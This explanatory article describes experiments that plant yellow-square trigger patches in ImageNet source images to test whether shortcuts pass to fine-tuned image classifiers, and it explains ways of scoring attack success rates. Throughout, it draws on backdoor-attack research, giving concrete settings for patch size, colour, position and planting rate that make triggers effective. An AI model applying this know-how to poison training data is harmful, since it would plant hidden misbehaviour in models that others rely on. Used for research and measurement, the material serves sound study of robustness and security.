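# Measuring inherited shortcut sensitivity in image classifiers with planted trigger patches

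## What the experiment is for and how it runs

Developers usually build an image classifier from a large model that someone else trained on someone else's pictures, rather than training one from scratch. The new classifier may also come to depend on any misleading cues that model uses. Researchers can test for this by planting trigger patches. They add a small fixed pattern, such as a yellow square, to some of the images that train one model, build a second model on top of the first, and check whether the pattern disturbs the second model's answers.

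### Classifiers and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are functions that use many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn pixel values into a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the answer. In training, a developer runs the network on labelled images and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The developer then checks accuracy on labelled images held back from training.

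Training an image classifier doesn't specify why a picture carries its label, so the network can use any cue that lowers the loss. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. A more worrying example in the paper is a pneumonia classifier that did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the scan, and it could guess reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

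The usual accuracy check misses this because developers normally split one collection at random into training and test images, so the grass sits behind the cows in both sets. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed. To expose a shortcut, somebody has to suspect the cue and then deliberately break its link to the label.

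### Building on a source model

Pretraining produces the *source model* through a first, large round of training on a general collection such as ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adapting the source model to a new and usually much smaller task produces the *downstream model*. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), a guide for users of the PyTorch software library, shows a typical case in which a model is adapted to tell ants from bees using about 120 training images of each, normally far too few to train a network from scratch.

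Developers commonly adapt the model in one of two ways. In *frozen-feature transfer*, the developer replaces the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into class scores, and trains only the new layer. In *full fine-tuning*, the developer also replaces the last layer, but training may change every weight in the network. On the ants and bees, Chilamkurthy reached about 95% accuracy with frozen features and 96% with full fine-tuning, each after roughly half a minute of training.

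*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical researcher who removes every misleading correlation from a small set of animal pictures, finds the set too small to train an accurate model, and downloads a pretrained one. Although the new data are clean, the pretrained model may already rely on a misleading cue. The experiment tests whether a model adapted from such a source still relies on the cue when the new data never contained it.

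One might expect training on the new task to wash the old cue out. Salman and colleagues give a reason for doubt, using the simplest classifier there is: a single weight vector $w$ that scores an image $x$ by the product $w^\top x$. Training on a new example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes a score into a probability. Whatever the bracket comes to, the step adds some multiple of the image $x_i$ to $w$. Now take a cue that corresponds to a direction $v$ at right angles to all the new images. No step ever changes $w^\top v$, so the classifier ends up exactly as sensitive to the cue as it began. Directions of this kind always exist when there are fewer new images than pixels, which is the normal situation in transfer learning. Deep networks are not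 linear, so this proves nothing about them directly. It does show that a cue's absence from the new data gives training no particular reason to remove it, and that only an experiment can settle how much survives.

### Why natural shortcuts are hard to trace

The first difficulty in testing for inherited shortcuts is knowing which shortcuts the source model has. If one were known, the obvious experiment would be to adapt the model and test for that shortcut again.

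*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined cues that people cannot see, namely the faint traces that JPEG compression, sharpening and different cameras leave in an image's pixels. In ImageNet, compression settings vary slightly from class to class. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means complete association, the link between compression settings and class is 0.047 for the standard 1,000-class collection and 0.067 for the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Although these associations are weak, networks trained on the larger collection were consistently more sensitive to such traces. Their training recipes also differed a little, so that comparison alone is not decisive. Nobody would identify JPEG quality as a shortcut by looking through ImageNet, and there is no reason to think it is the only shortcut people would miss.

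A visible cue brings a different problem, because the new data may contain it too. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied an ImageNet-trained network on chest X-rays that had text stamped in the corner. They singled out one attention head, a component that weights some parts of an image more heavily than others. This head favoured the stamped corner over the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays, and it still did so in 121 of those 123 after they fine-tuned every layer on X-rays. The network may have inherited this sensitivity, but it could also have learned it afresh, because the new X-rays were stamped too. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the text stayed useful during fine-tuning because it tracks how common disease is at each institution. We can't tell from these data whether the sensitivity was old or new. They also don't establish that the network's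 answer depends on the text, because switching the head off changed predictions about as often on the unaffected images as on the affected ones.

The initial strength of a natural shortcut can also be hard to measure. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured social biases, such as gender and skin-tone bias, in 29 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then built image question-answering and captioning systems on top of each version and measured bias again. Across 28 correlation analyses, they found no consistent relation between bias before and after. They suggest that adaptation made the models' internal representations converge, which would dilute whatever the originals contributed. That may well be right, but the missing correlation is hard to interpret because the starting measurements were unstable. For example, the model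 with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole image set had the highest on pictures of guitars.

A planted cue avoids most of this. The experimenter knows how many source images carry the cue and which labels it appears with, and can make sure that the new data contain none of it. Stojnić and colleagues did something similar with their invisible traces. They recompressed all the ImageNet training images, assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each class, and varied the probability that an image received its own class's setting instead of a random one. As that probability rose, the trained networks became more sensitive to compression. When it was zero, a simple classifier using the network's features could identify the setting barely better than chance. Because they set the correlation themselves, they could measure its effect, which had only been suspected in ImageNet.

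A coloured patch is a cruder cue but a more convenient one. It is quick to add, easy to see, and has no natural connection to any animal or object. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep and fine-tuned a network to distinguish sheep from cows. On test images without the square, the network often misclassified sheep as cows. They were testing a technique for tracing wrong answers back to regions of the training images, and because they had planted the square, they already knew the correct explanation. They added it to the fine-tuning data, so their experiment concerns how a model acquires a shortcut. Studying inheritance requires adding the patch one stage earlier, in the pretraining data.

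### From attack to measurement

The idea of planting a patch one stage earlier comes from computer security. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model misclassifies any input containing a particular pattern, the *trigger*, and behaves normally otherwise. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first attack of this type. The paper's best-known example is a traffic-sign classifier that labels a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

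Gu and colleagues gave their attacker two goals. The tampered model had to stay accurate on ordinary images, or the customer would reject it, and its predictions on images with the trigger had to differ from those of an honestly trained model. They also considered a customer who downloads a tampered classifier of US traffic signs and retrains it on untampered pictures of Swedish ones. For comparison, they retrained an untampered US classifier the same way, and found that the trigger lowered accuracy considerably more in the classifier that had been tampered with.

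That comparison needed little change to serve as a measurement, and Salman and colleagues used it for that purpose. The patch can be as conspicuous as a yellow square because an experimenter, unlike an attacker, doesn't need the trigger to escape notice or cause errors on demand. The experiment measures the difference between two downstream models, one built on a model trained with the patch and one built on a model trained without it. A difference of zero would make an attack worthless, but here it would be as much of a finding as a large one.

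The trigger is also planted differently. In the standard attack, the attacker adds the trigger to randomly selected images and relabels them all as one chosen class. Salman and colleagues instead added it to images of dogs and left the labels alone, so the patched images were still correctly labelled. The yellow square then tends to appear with dogs, as grass tends to appear with cows.

There is some theoretical support for using a yellow square as a stand-in for grass. NIST reports a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. In training, both the square and the grass are pixels that help predict a label. But they may not pass to a downstream model equally easily. The square has the same shape and colour every time, while grass varies with the light, the season and the camera, and that difference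 could matter a good deal.

### The procedure in outline

The experiment runs in six steps. The particulars here are those of Salman and colleagues, who write of "bias" where this account has "shortcut".

1. Choose a patch and a group of source images to carry it. They chose a yellow square and the dogs of ImageNet, which make up 118 of its 1,000 classes.
2. Prepare two versions of the source dataset. In one, add the patch to a set share of the group (the *planting rate*), for instance 10% of the dogs, and keep all labels as they are. Leave the other version untouched.
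3. Train one source model on each version, with the same network design and the same training settings. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network.
4. Adapt both source models to the same new task, by frozen-feature transfer or by full fine-tuning, on data that never contain the patch. Their new tasks came from public datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, food and other subjects. The downstream model with the untouched source is the *clean-source control*.
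5. Add the patch to test images from the new task and record, for each downstream model, the *attack success rate* (ASR), which is the share of correctly classified images that the patch turns into errors. The name is a leftover from the security literature.
6. Subtract the control's ASR from the ASR of the model with the patched source. This *ASR difference* is the estimate of what the downstream model inherited.

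The subtraction is needed because a yellow square can cause errors without any inheritance, for example by covering the part of a bird that identifies it. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so Salman and colleagues repeated their main comparisons over five random trials.

Step 5 counts a change from a right answer to any wrong one, because many of the new tasks don't have the label "dog", which accompanied the square in the source data. In a model that sorts cars by make, for example, the experiment can detect a leftover sensitivity, meaning that the square still alters the network's internal description of the image enough to change the answer, even if no recognisable association between the square and dogs survives.

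The procedure also requires control over pretraining, because the experimenter has to train the source model twice, once with the patch and once without. This was practical for Salman and colleagues, who could train an ImageNet model in about an hour on a single graphics processor. The method cannot be used on a finished model downloaded from elsewhere, because its training images are already fixed and often secret.

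## Choosing the patch and planting it in the source images

Before training, the experimenter must choose what the patch looks like, which and how many source images carry it, and whether their labels change. If these choices go wrong, the source model never learns to use the patch, and a downstream model has nothing to inherit. Most of the evidence on what a network will learn comes from research on backdoor attacks. Attackers use the patch for a different purpose, but they train networks in much the same way.

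### Size, colour and position

Published attacks have used patches ranging from a single pixel to 25% of the image, and have put them in anywhere from 0.5% to 50% of the training images, which makes the results hard to compare. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, varied these settings systematically. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). On each dataset, they trained four network designs with a square patch 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image. The patch was black, white or green, was placed in the middle or in one of the four corners, and appeared in 0.5% to 2% of the training images. They repeated each experiment five times. Including some runs with subtler triggers, they trained 11,120 models with a trigger and 60 without one.

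They relabelled every patched image as one chosen class, as an attacker would. They measured the targeted attack success rate (ASR), here the share of patched test images that the model assigns to the chosen class.

Patch size mattered more than the share of images patched. In one comparison, with the patch in 1% of the images, enlarging its side from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the ASR of a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. On MNIST, AlexNet, an older design, stayed at around 10% with the two smaller patches, roughly what a model that ignored the patch would score on ten classes, and reached up to 80% with the largest. Patching more images raised the ASR considerably when the patch was small but hardly at all when it was large. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the largest patch would be only about 18 pixels across and cover 0.64% of the area. An experimenter who doesn't need to hide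 the patch has little reason to use a smaller one, although a patch that is too large starts to cover the object itself.

A patch's colour matters mainly because it affects contrast with the background. Black squares in the corners of MNIST digits had little effect because the background is already black, while white ones worked well. On CIFAR-10, the smallest patch at the lowest rate scored about 10% in GoogLeNet when it was black and almost 90% when it was white. The two squares were in different corners, but small patches worked about equally well in every corner of CIFAR-10 images, so colour is the likelier explanation.

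Position had opposite effects on different datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked better in the corners than in the middle. On TinyImageNet, they worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners, where only a large green square had any success, with an ASR of up to 40%. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects in TinyImageNet are less centred, but they didn't test this explanation. They conclude that no colour or position is best everywhere. Settings that work on one dataset may therefore fail on a new one.

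A plain patch also has an advantage over less visible patterns. Abad and colleagues tried a faint pattern that differs from image to image and a slight warping of the whole picture. At the highest rate, the faint pattern reached at most 90% and the warping at most 59%, compared with 99% for the patch. Salman and colleagues' released code includes three cues: the yellow square, a fixed pattern of random noise, and hats.

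Abad and colleagues put the patch into the fine-tuning data of networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, whereas an inheritance experiment must keep the patch out of the fine-tuning data. Their study therefore helps with planting, because it shows which patches a network learns readily, but it does not test whether the effect would pass to another model.

The study may be too pessimistic even as a guide to planting. In three of the four designs, they trained only the last layer and the layers that rescale the network's internal values, so the network had to detect the patch largely with features it already had. When they trained only the last layer of AlexNet, the ASR was close to 0%, but the patch began to work once they trained all three layers of the final block. They infer that a patch is easier to plant when a network trains from scratch, as the source model does in an inheritance experiment.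 That could explain why corner patches mostly failed on TinyImageNet, while Salman and colleagues succeeded with a corner square on ImageNet, which has similar photographs.

### Which images carry the patch, and under what label

Suppose an attacker follows the standard backdoor recipe with "dog" as the chosen class, and one of the randomly selected pictures shows a ship. The training set then contains a ship with a yellow square on it, labelled "dog". Nothing about the ship supports that label, so the network can reduce the loss either by memorising the picture or by learning that the square means "dog" whatever else the picture shows. With thousands of such pictures, learning the square is much easier than memorising each one.

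In Salman and colleagues' version, a beagle with a yellow square keeps the label "beagle", so the network could classify the image from the dog alone. Because the square appears on all 118 dog classes, it narrows the answer from 1,000 classes to 118, but the network still has to work out the breed. If the classes are equally common, the square provides about 3 of the 10 bits needed to pick one class out of 1,000, whereas a relabelled patch provides all 10.

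Natural shortcuts are more like the patched beagle, because the images that contain them are correctly labeled. In photographs of cows on grass, the network comes to rely on the grass as well as the animal because the grass helps a little on many images. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) describes a natural shortcut that looks like a planted patch. Networks trained on ImageNet treat a watermark as evidence for the class "carton", presumably because photographs of cartons often carry one. Adding a transparent watermark to ImageNet's validation images lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on average across models, and lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The label "carton" is correct for the watermarked cartons, so a network can acquire a strong overlay shortcut without any false labels.

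Keeping the labels also interferes less with what else the network learns. Labelling a patched ship image "dog" links the square to dogs, but it also weakens the link between hulls and the class "ship". The source model would then differ from its clean counterpart in two ways, and the experiment is only about the first. Salman and colleagues write that their version "hopefully leaves the existing correlations supported by the source dataset intact". Their caution is warranted, because a network that relies on the square may learn somewhat less about dogs.

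Leaving the labels unchanged weakens the pressure to learn the patch, because the network can get the label right from the animal alone and is more likely to make little use of the square. Label-changing studies such as that of Abad and colleagues therefore probably overstate how easily a network learns a label-preserving patch, although their use of mostly frozen networks probably biases the results in the other direction. There is no good way to estimate the net effect without running the experiment.

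Dogs are a convenient group to patch because ImageNet has so many images of them. If its 1.2 million images were spread evenly over its classes, the 118 dog classes would hold about 140,000. A single class would hold about 1,200, and a patch found only in that class would identify the label.

Even with correct labels, a patch planted only in dog images differs from grass because it is a perfect sign of a dog. Grass is only a moderately good sign of a cow, since it also appears behind horses, golfers and picnics. To imitate grass more closely, an experimenter could also patch a smaller share of the images in other classes, much as Stojnić and colleagues gave some images a random compression setting instead of the one assigned to their class.

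### How many images to patch

A planting rate of 5% sounds like a weak association between the patch and dogs, but it is weak in only one direction. Write $r$ for the planting rate. If the experimenter patches only dogs, then in the training data

$$P(\text{patch}\mid\text{dog}) = r, \qquad P(\text{dog}\mid\text{patch}) = 1.$$

The patch appears in a small fraction of the dog images and in no other images, so it always predicts the dog label. Changing that fraction changes how often the network sees the patch during training, but not how reliably the patch predicts the label.

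Bacha and George ran a small experiment with correctly labelled dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10. They put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the training images of dogs. They tried 17 shares from 0% to 100% and trained the same small network from scratch each time. Then they measured accuracy on test images of ships with the square, to see whether the patch makes the network predict "dog", and of dogs without it, to see whether the network fails to recognise dogs when the patch is missing.

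Accuracy fell on both patched ships and unpatched dogs as the share of training dogs with the patch rose. The network quickly began to misclassify patched ships as dogs, but it continued to recognise unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs carried the patch. This is what we would expect from the two probabilities. At a planting rate of 50%, half the training dogs have no square, so the network must still learn what a dog looks like. But every square in the training images appears on a dog, so the network also learns to treat a square as evidence of one. The ship test is therefore much more sensitive, and an experimenter who tested only ordinary dogs would miss the shortcut at most planting rates.

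Bacha and George also checked that the square was responsible. For five patched ships at each share, they found the ten training images that pushed the network most towards the wrong answer, and marked the most influential 10% of pixels in those images. As the share rose, more of the marked pixels fell inside the square. The sample is small, but this pattern agrees with the accuracy results.

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues likewise found that patching more dogs made the source model more sensitive to the square, although the downstream models did not show this trend. At very high patching rates, few unpatched dogs remain, so the network can rely too little on real dog features, which makes the source model worse overall as well as biased.

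Rates are not directly comparable between studies because their denominators differ. Salman and colleagues, like Bacha and George, give rates as a share of the dog images, whereas Abad and colleagues give them as a share of the whole training set. Ten per cent of ImageNet's dogs is about 14,000 images, or roughly 1.2% of the dataset, in the middle of the range Abad and colleagues tested. Five per cent of the dogs in the three-class CIFAR-10 experiment is about 1.7% of the training images.

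### Why a small planted signal is learned at all

It may seem odd that a network would bother with a pattern that appears in 1% of its training images. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer an explanation based on a model small enough to solve exactly. Their data consist of two classes of points, each scattered around its own mean with Gaussian noise. They take a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shift those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and give them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger and $\alpha$ is its strength. The classifier is

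$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. The term $w^\top x$ is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term measures how far $x$ extends along a direction $u$, and the number $\beta$ sets how much that counts.

Seddik and Seddik compare two regimes. In the linear regime, $\beta$ is zero, so the model cannot develop its own feature. In the feature-learning regime, $u$ aligns with the trigger and training determines $\beta$. Suppose the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes and $\pi$ is small.

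In the linear regime, the shifted points move the average of the data along $v$ by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, and training tilts $w$ by a proportional amount. The trigger moves a test point by $\alpha$ along $v$, so its score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. With feature learning, the squared term is about $\alpha^2$ on the shifted points, and training sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term contributes another factor of $\alpha^2$ on a triggered test point, so the score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2 \times \alpha^2 = \pi\alpha^4$.

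To keep the effect constant as $\pi$ shrinks, the trigger must grow as

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(linear)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(feature learning)}.$$

If the number of triggered examples is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a linear model but only about three times as strong for a feature-learning model. The feature-learning model in effect learns a detector for the trigger, and this detector responds disproportionately to large inputs.

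The analysis assumes that $u$ points at the trigger, which favors its conclusion. Seddik and Seddik therefore also trained $u$ along with the other parameters, with 10% of one class shifted. The trained $u$ reached between 64% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger, depending on the trigger's strength. Training seems to find the trigger's direction, though imperfectly, even when it isn't set in advance.

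The paper's most striking numbers come from MNIST. In distinguishing 3s from 8s, with a trigger of strength 1 on 1% of the source class, the ASR was 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 in the linear regime. Clean accuracy also differed, at 0.97 and 0.85 respectively. The theory predicts equal clean accuracy in the two regimes when $\pi$ is small, so these models must differ in more than the trigger detector, and the detector can't explain the whole ASR gap. According to the paper's stated protocol, the data were samples from Gaussian distributions fitted to the digits.

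The synthetic data give a fairer comparison, because clean accuracy there was 0.93 in both regimes. At the same 1% rate and a strength of 1, the ASR was 0.08 in both. At a strength of 5, it was 0.70 with feature learning and 0.33 without. This result is less dramatic than the one on MNIST, but it fits the theory better, since a fourth power exceeds a square only once $\alpha$ is large enough. Seddik and Seddik also trained an ordinary network on four datasets with its features either frozen or free to change. At every rate they tried, a weaker trigger was enough when the features were free to change.

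Unlike the yellow square, the trigger in this work is a pattern spread over the whole image, along the direction in which pictures of one class vary most. The labels are also false, so the exponents shouldn't be used to calculate how many dogs to patch. The mechanism probably does carry over, in that a source model trained from scratch is free to learn a feature for the square and needs relatively few examples to do it. AlexNet fits this account, since it didn't respond to the patch until Abad and colleagues let more of its layers change.

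### How cropping can remove the patch

Even a well-chosen patch planted in enough images may rarely reach the network, because most image classifiers train on altered copies of their pictures. In *random resized cropping*, the software cuts a random rectangle out of the picture and stretches it to the standard size, using a different rectangle each time the picture comes up. This teaches the network to recognise a dog at many sizes and positions, but it can easily crop out a patch in the corner.

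Random crops can often miss the patch entirely. Salman and colleagues loaded their images with the FFCV library, whose random crops cover 8% to 100% of the picture's area by default. Suppose the patch is in the extreme corner, its side is 8% of the picture's, and a square crop covers half the area. The crop's side is about 71% of the picture's, so its edge can start anywhere in the remaining 29%. It overlaps the patch horizontally only if it starts in the first 8%, which has a probability of about $0.08/0.29 \approx 0.27$. The same is true vertically, so the probability of overlapping in both directions is about $0.27^2 \approx 0.07$. About 93% of such crops would therefore contain none of the patch.

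Averaged over the full range of crop sizes, and still assuming square crops, about 70% of crops would miss the patch entirely, and many of the rest would include only part of it. If the experimenter patched 10% of the dog images before cropping, a patch would appear in only about 3% of them in each pass through the data. These patches would vary in size, because a small crop is magnified more than a large one. Salman and colleagues also flipped training images from left to right at random, which would move any patch already in the image to the corner on the other side.

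Adding the patch after the crop and flip is a simple way to ensure that every image chosen to carry it has a whole patch, always the same size and in the same place. Patching first may be more realistic, since a real watermark gets cropped along with the photograph. But the experimenter should know which order was used, because cropping after patching can leave fewer images with a whole patch than the nominal planting rate implies.

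The order matters even more in testing. If the test software adds the patch and then crops it away, it counts an unpatched image as a patched one, and a model that relies heavily on the patch will look resistant to it. Even the usual fixed centre crop can cause this. A common version shrinks the picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which removes 16 pixels from each side. This would reduce a corner patch 20 pixels wide to a strip or speck 4 pixels across.

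This could affect the main experiment, because Salman and colleagues list random resized cropping among their test settings as well as their training settings. Researchers normally avoid random cropping in testing so that the input is the same every time. If Salman and colleagues patched the test images before cropping, their ASRs would understate how sensitive the models were.

The design of their software suggests that they did not. In the Salman and colleagues code, the user sets the type of patch and the percentage of images to patch when starting a training run, so the program apparently adds patches as it runs and does not need a patched copy of ImageNet on disk. It reads images through FFCV. According to *Working with images*, a guide to that library, the random-crop decoder crops and resizes each image as it reads it, before any other operation, so a step that added a square would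 naturally come after the crop. This is an inference, because the instructions for the code don't specify the order. Anyone repeating the experiment can check the order in their own version by saving a few dozen images as they enter the network and looking at them.

### Checks before transfer

Two measurements on the source models show whether the planting worked. Making them first takes much less work than adapting the models to ten new tasks and then discovering a problem.

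The experimenter should first confirm that the patched source model responds to the patch by adding it to source test images, especially images from classes that never carried it, as Bacha and George did with ships. If the model has learned the shortcut, it should make more errors on these images than the clean source model does, and many of the wrong answers should be dog breeds. The comparison with the clean source model is as necessary here as it is downstream because, in the model that Seddik and Seddik analyse, a trigger that happens to point towards the other class causes errors even in a classifier that has never seen it. Testing only on dogs would be a mistake, since a square the model associates with dogs may well help it classify them correctly.

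If the patched source model barely responds to the patch, the experiment should stop there. A downstream ASR difference of zero would not be evidence that transfer removes shortcuts, because the source model had barely learned to use the patch in the first place. Likely remedies are a larger patch, better contrast, a higher planting rate, or adding the patch after the crop.

The experimenter also needs to check that the two source models are about equally accurate on images without the patch. Otherwise the patched source may just be a worse starting point, and a downstream model built on it might make more errors under any disturbance. In the experiments of Abad and colleagues, the loss of clean accuracy was nearly always below one percentage point. The exception was ResNet on TinyImageNet, which fell from 83.96% to 81.90% when they patched 2% of the images. Chance is an unlikely explanation,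 because its clean runs had a standard deviation of only 0.19 points. The experimenter can make the same comparison by repeating the clean training several times.

Overall accuracy can hide a loss of accuracy on dogs, which is the damage that matters most here. Dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet's classes, so a model that lost 10 points of accuracy on dogs would lose only about 1.2 points overall. Comparing the two models separately on unpatched dogs is therefore worthwhile.

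Equal clean accuracy does not show whether the model learned the patch. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, planting a small share of triggers leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged even as the ASR climbs, and Bacha and George's network still recognised ordinary dogs long after it had begun to classify patched ships as dogs. A source model is ready for transfer only when it passes both the clean accuracy and ASR checks.

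## Computing the attack success rate

After adapting the source model to a new task, the experimenter scores the downstream model's predictions on thousands of test images. There are three common ways to do this, and they can give quite different numbers for the same model. Salman and colleagues count the images that the model classifies correctly without the patch but incorrectly with it. Security researchers more often count the patched images that the model assigns to one chosen class, and some studies compare accuracy with and without the patch.

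### The untargeted score

Salman and colleagues define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(C, T) = \Pr[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\,].$$

Here $x$ is a test image, $y$ is its correct label, and $C(x)$ is the class that the classifier $C$ assigns to the image. $T$ adds the patch, a yellow square, so $C(T(x))$ is the class assigned to the patched image. The vertical bar means "given that", so the calculation includes only images that the classifier gets right without the patch. $\Pr$ is the probability for a randomly drawn image, which the experimenter estimates from the test set.

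The score is *untargeted* because any wrong answer counts.

Counting only images that the model classifies correctly without the patch excludes errors that the patch didn't cause. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai et al., 2022) reports success rates both with and without this restriction. For one trigger, planted without changing any labels in a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the rate was 30.00% on all test images and 2.78% on the correctly classified ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on 50 images in which the model misclassified 14 without the trigger and one of the other 36 only when the trigger was added. In that case, 14 of the 15 errors behind the 30.00% rate were unrelated to the trigger.

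The formula also assumes that the model always makes the same prediction for the same image. Random cropping at test time breaks this assumption, because the patched and unpatched versions of an image may be cropped differently, and that alone may change the prediction. An easy check is to run the whole calculation with a $T$ that leaves images unchanged, which should give an ASR of exactly zero.

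### The same answers counted three ways

In an invented example, a downstream model sorts 10,000 test images into ten equally common classes, one of which is "frog". Without the patch, it classifies 9,000 of them correctly. With the patch, it misclassifies 1,800 of those 9,000 and correctly classifies 150 of the other 1,000.

| | Right with patch | Wrong with patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without patch | 7,200 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
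| Wrong without patch | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,350 | 2,650 | 10,000 |

The untargeted ASR uses only the top row: 1,800 / 9,000 = 20.0%.

The plain drop in accuracy uses the totals. Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 73.5%, or by 16.5 percentage points. This is smaller than the ASR partly because it is a share of all the images, and partly because the 150 corrections cancel some of the damage. If $A$ is the accuracy without the patch and $R$ is the share of initially wrong images that the patch corrects, then

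$$\text{accuracy drop} = A \cdot \mathrm{ASR} - (1 - A)\,R = 0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.165.$$

Adding a yellow square to an image can correct a classifier's mistake, because many mistakes are close calls that a small disturbance can change. In the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the accuracy of the Swedish classifier built from an untampered source model rose from 69.5% to 71.9% on information signs when the signs carried the trigger. The trigger must have corrected more of these classifications than it spoiled, so the number it spoiled cannot be calculated from the change in accuracy.

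The accuracy of the classifier with the tampered source fell from 74.9% to 61.6% across all the Swedish signs, a drop of 13.3 points. If the trigger corrected none of the misclassified signs, the untargeted ASR was 13.3 / 74.9, or about 18%. If it corrected all of them, the ASR was about 51%. The high end is very unlikely, but the published accuracies don't rule it out. The "clean accuracy drop" in Abad and colleagues compares a patched model with a clean one on images without the patch, so it is a different measure.

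The *targeted* ASR is the usual score in research on backdoor attacks, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, use it to compare a large number of attacks and defences. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, write it for a class $c$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_c = \frac{\text{number of images misclassified as } c}{\text{number of images that do not belong to } c}.$$

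In the example, 9,000 images are not frogs. (These are not the same 9,000 that the model classified correctly.) With the patch, the model classifies 1,080 of the non-frog images as frogs, so the targeted ASR for "frog" is 1,080 / 9,000 = 12.0%.

The denominator leaves out real frogs, because labelling them as frogs is correct. If the experimenter included them, a model that ignored the patch would score about 10%, since it would call roughly a tenth of the images frogs. Even without them, such a model would score above zero, because it mistakes some other images for frogs. If the 1,000 errors it made before the patch was added were spread evenly over the classes, about 100 would be other images called frogs, for a score of 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues note that this baseline differs between datasets. Their tasks had only two classes, so every error went to the other class and the baseline was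 roughly the model's error rate. For one of their untampered networks, that was 7.6% in sorting waste and 0.1% in telling two traffic signs apart. The experimenter can measure the baseline by calculating the same score without the patch.

### When the new task has no class for the patch

A targeted score counts predictions of a particular class, but many new tasks have no "dog" class. If the task is to sort aircraft by type, nothing in the source data indicates which type a yellow square should resemble.

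The class that a patch leads to may change between fine-tuning runs. Zhang and colleagues trained source models so that each of six small chessboard patches produced its own fixed internal description, whatever else was in the picture. They then fine-tuned these models on ordinary images for three tasks: telling organic from recyclable waste, cats from dogs, and one traffic sign from another. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. In VGGNet, an older network design, most patches sent nearly all images to a single class in each run, but the class depended on the seed.

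This happens because of the new last layer, which has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and computes that class's score for an internal description $h$ as $w_k^\top h$. If the patch always produces the description $v$, the model picks the class with the largest $w_k^\top v$. The weights start at random values, and the fine-tuning images never contain the patch. If the descriptions of the fine-tuning images have little in common with $v$, training barely changes $w_k^\top v$, much as it left the weight along the unused direction unchanged in the linear classifier described earlier. The random starting weights then largely determine which class the model assigns to patched images.

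If an experimenter decided in advance to measure the targeted ASR for "dog", the score could be close to 100% under one seed and close to zero under another, even with the same source model and patch. The untargeted ASR would correctly show that the model was equally sensitive to the patch in both runs. It would be about 50% each time if cats and dogs were equally common, because the patch would make the model misclassify either nearly all the cats or nearly all the dogs.

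Zhang and colleagues dealt with the problem by first finding which class each patch led to from an input containing only the patch. They then reported the best ASR for each class over the five seeds. Reporting the best ASR is reasonable for showing how bad an attack can get, but it would overstate a typical result. Choosing the class that gained the most images in the patched test results has a similar flaw, because with hundreds of classes, one will probably gain a fair number by luck.

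The seed may matter less in some networks. When Zhang and colleagues used a version of VGGNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, all six patches led to the same class in two of the three tasks, apparently under every seed. They saw the same tendency in ResNet, the family Salman and colleagues mostly used. A targeted score might be more stable in these networks, but the experimenter would still have to find the class first. Zhang and colleagues also forced the patch to produce a fixed description, whereas a yellow square on correctly labelled dogs has a less uniform effect and may send different images to different classes.

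### Where the errors go

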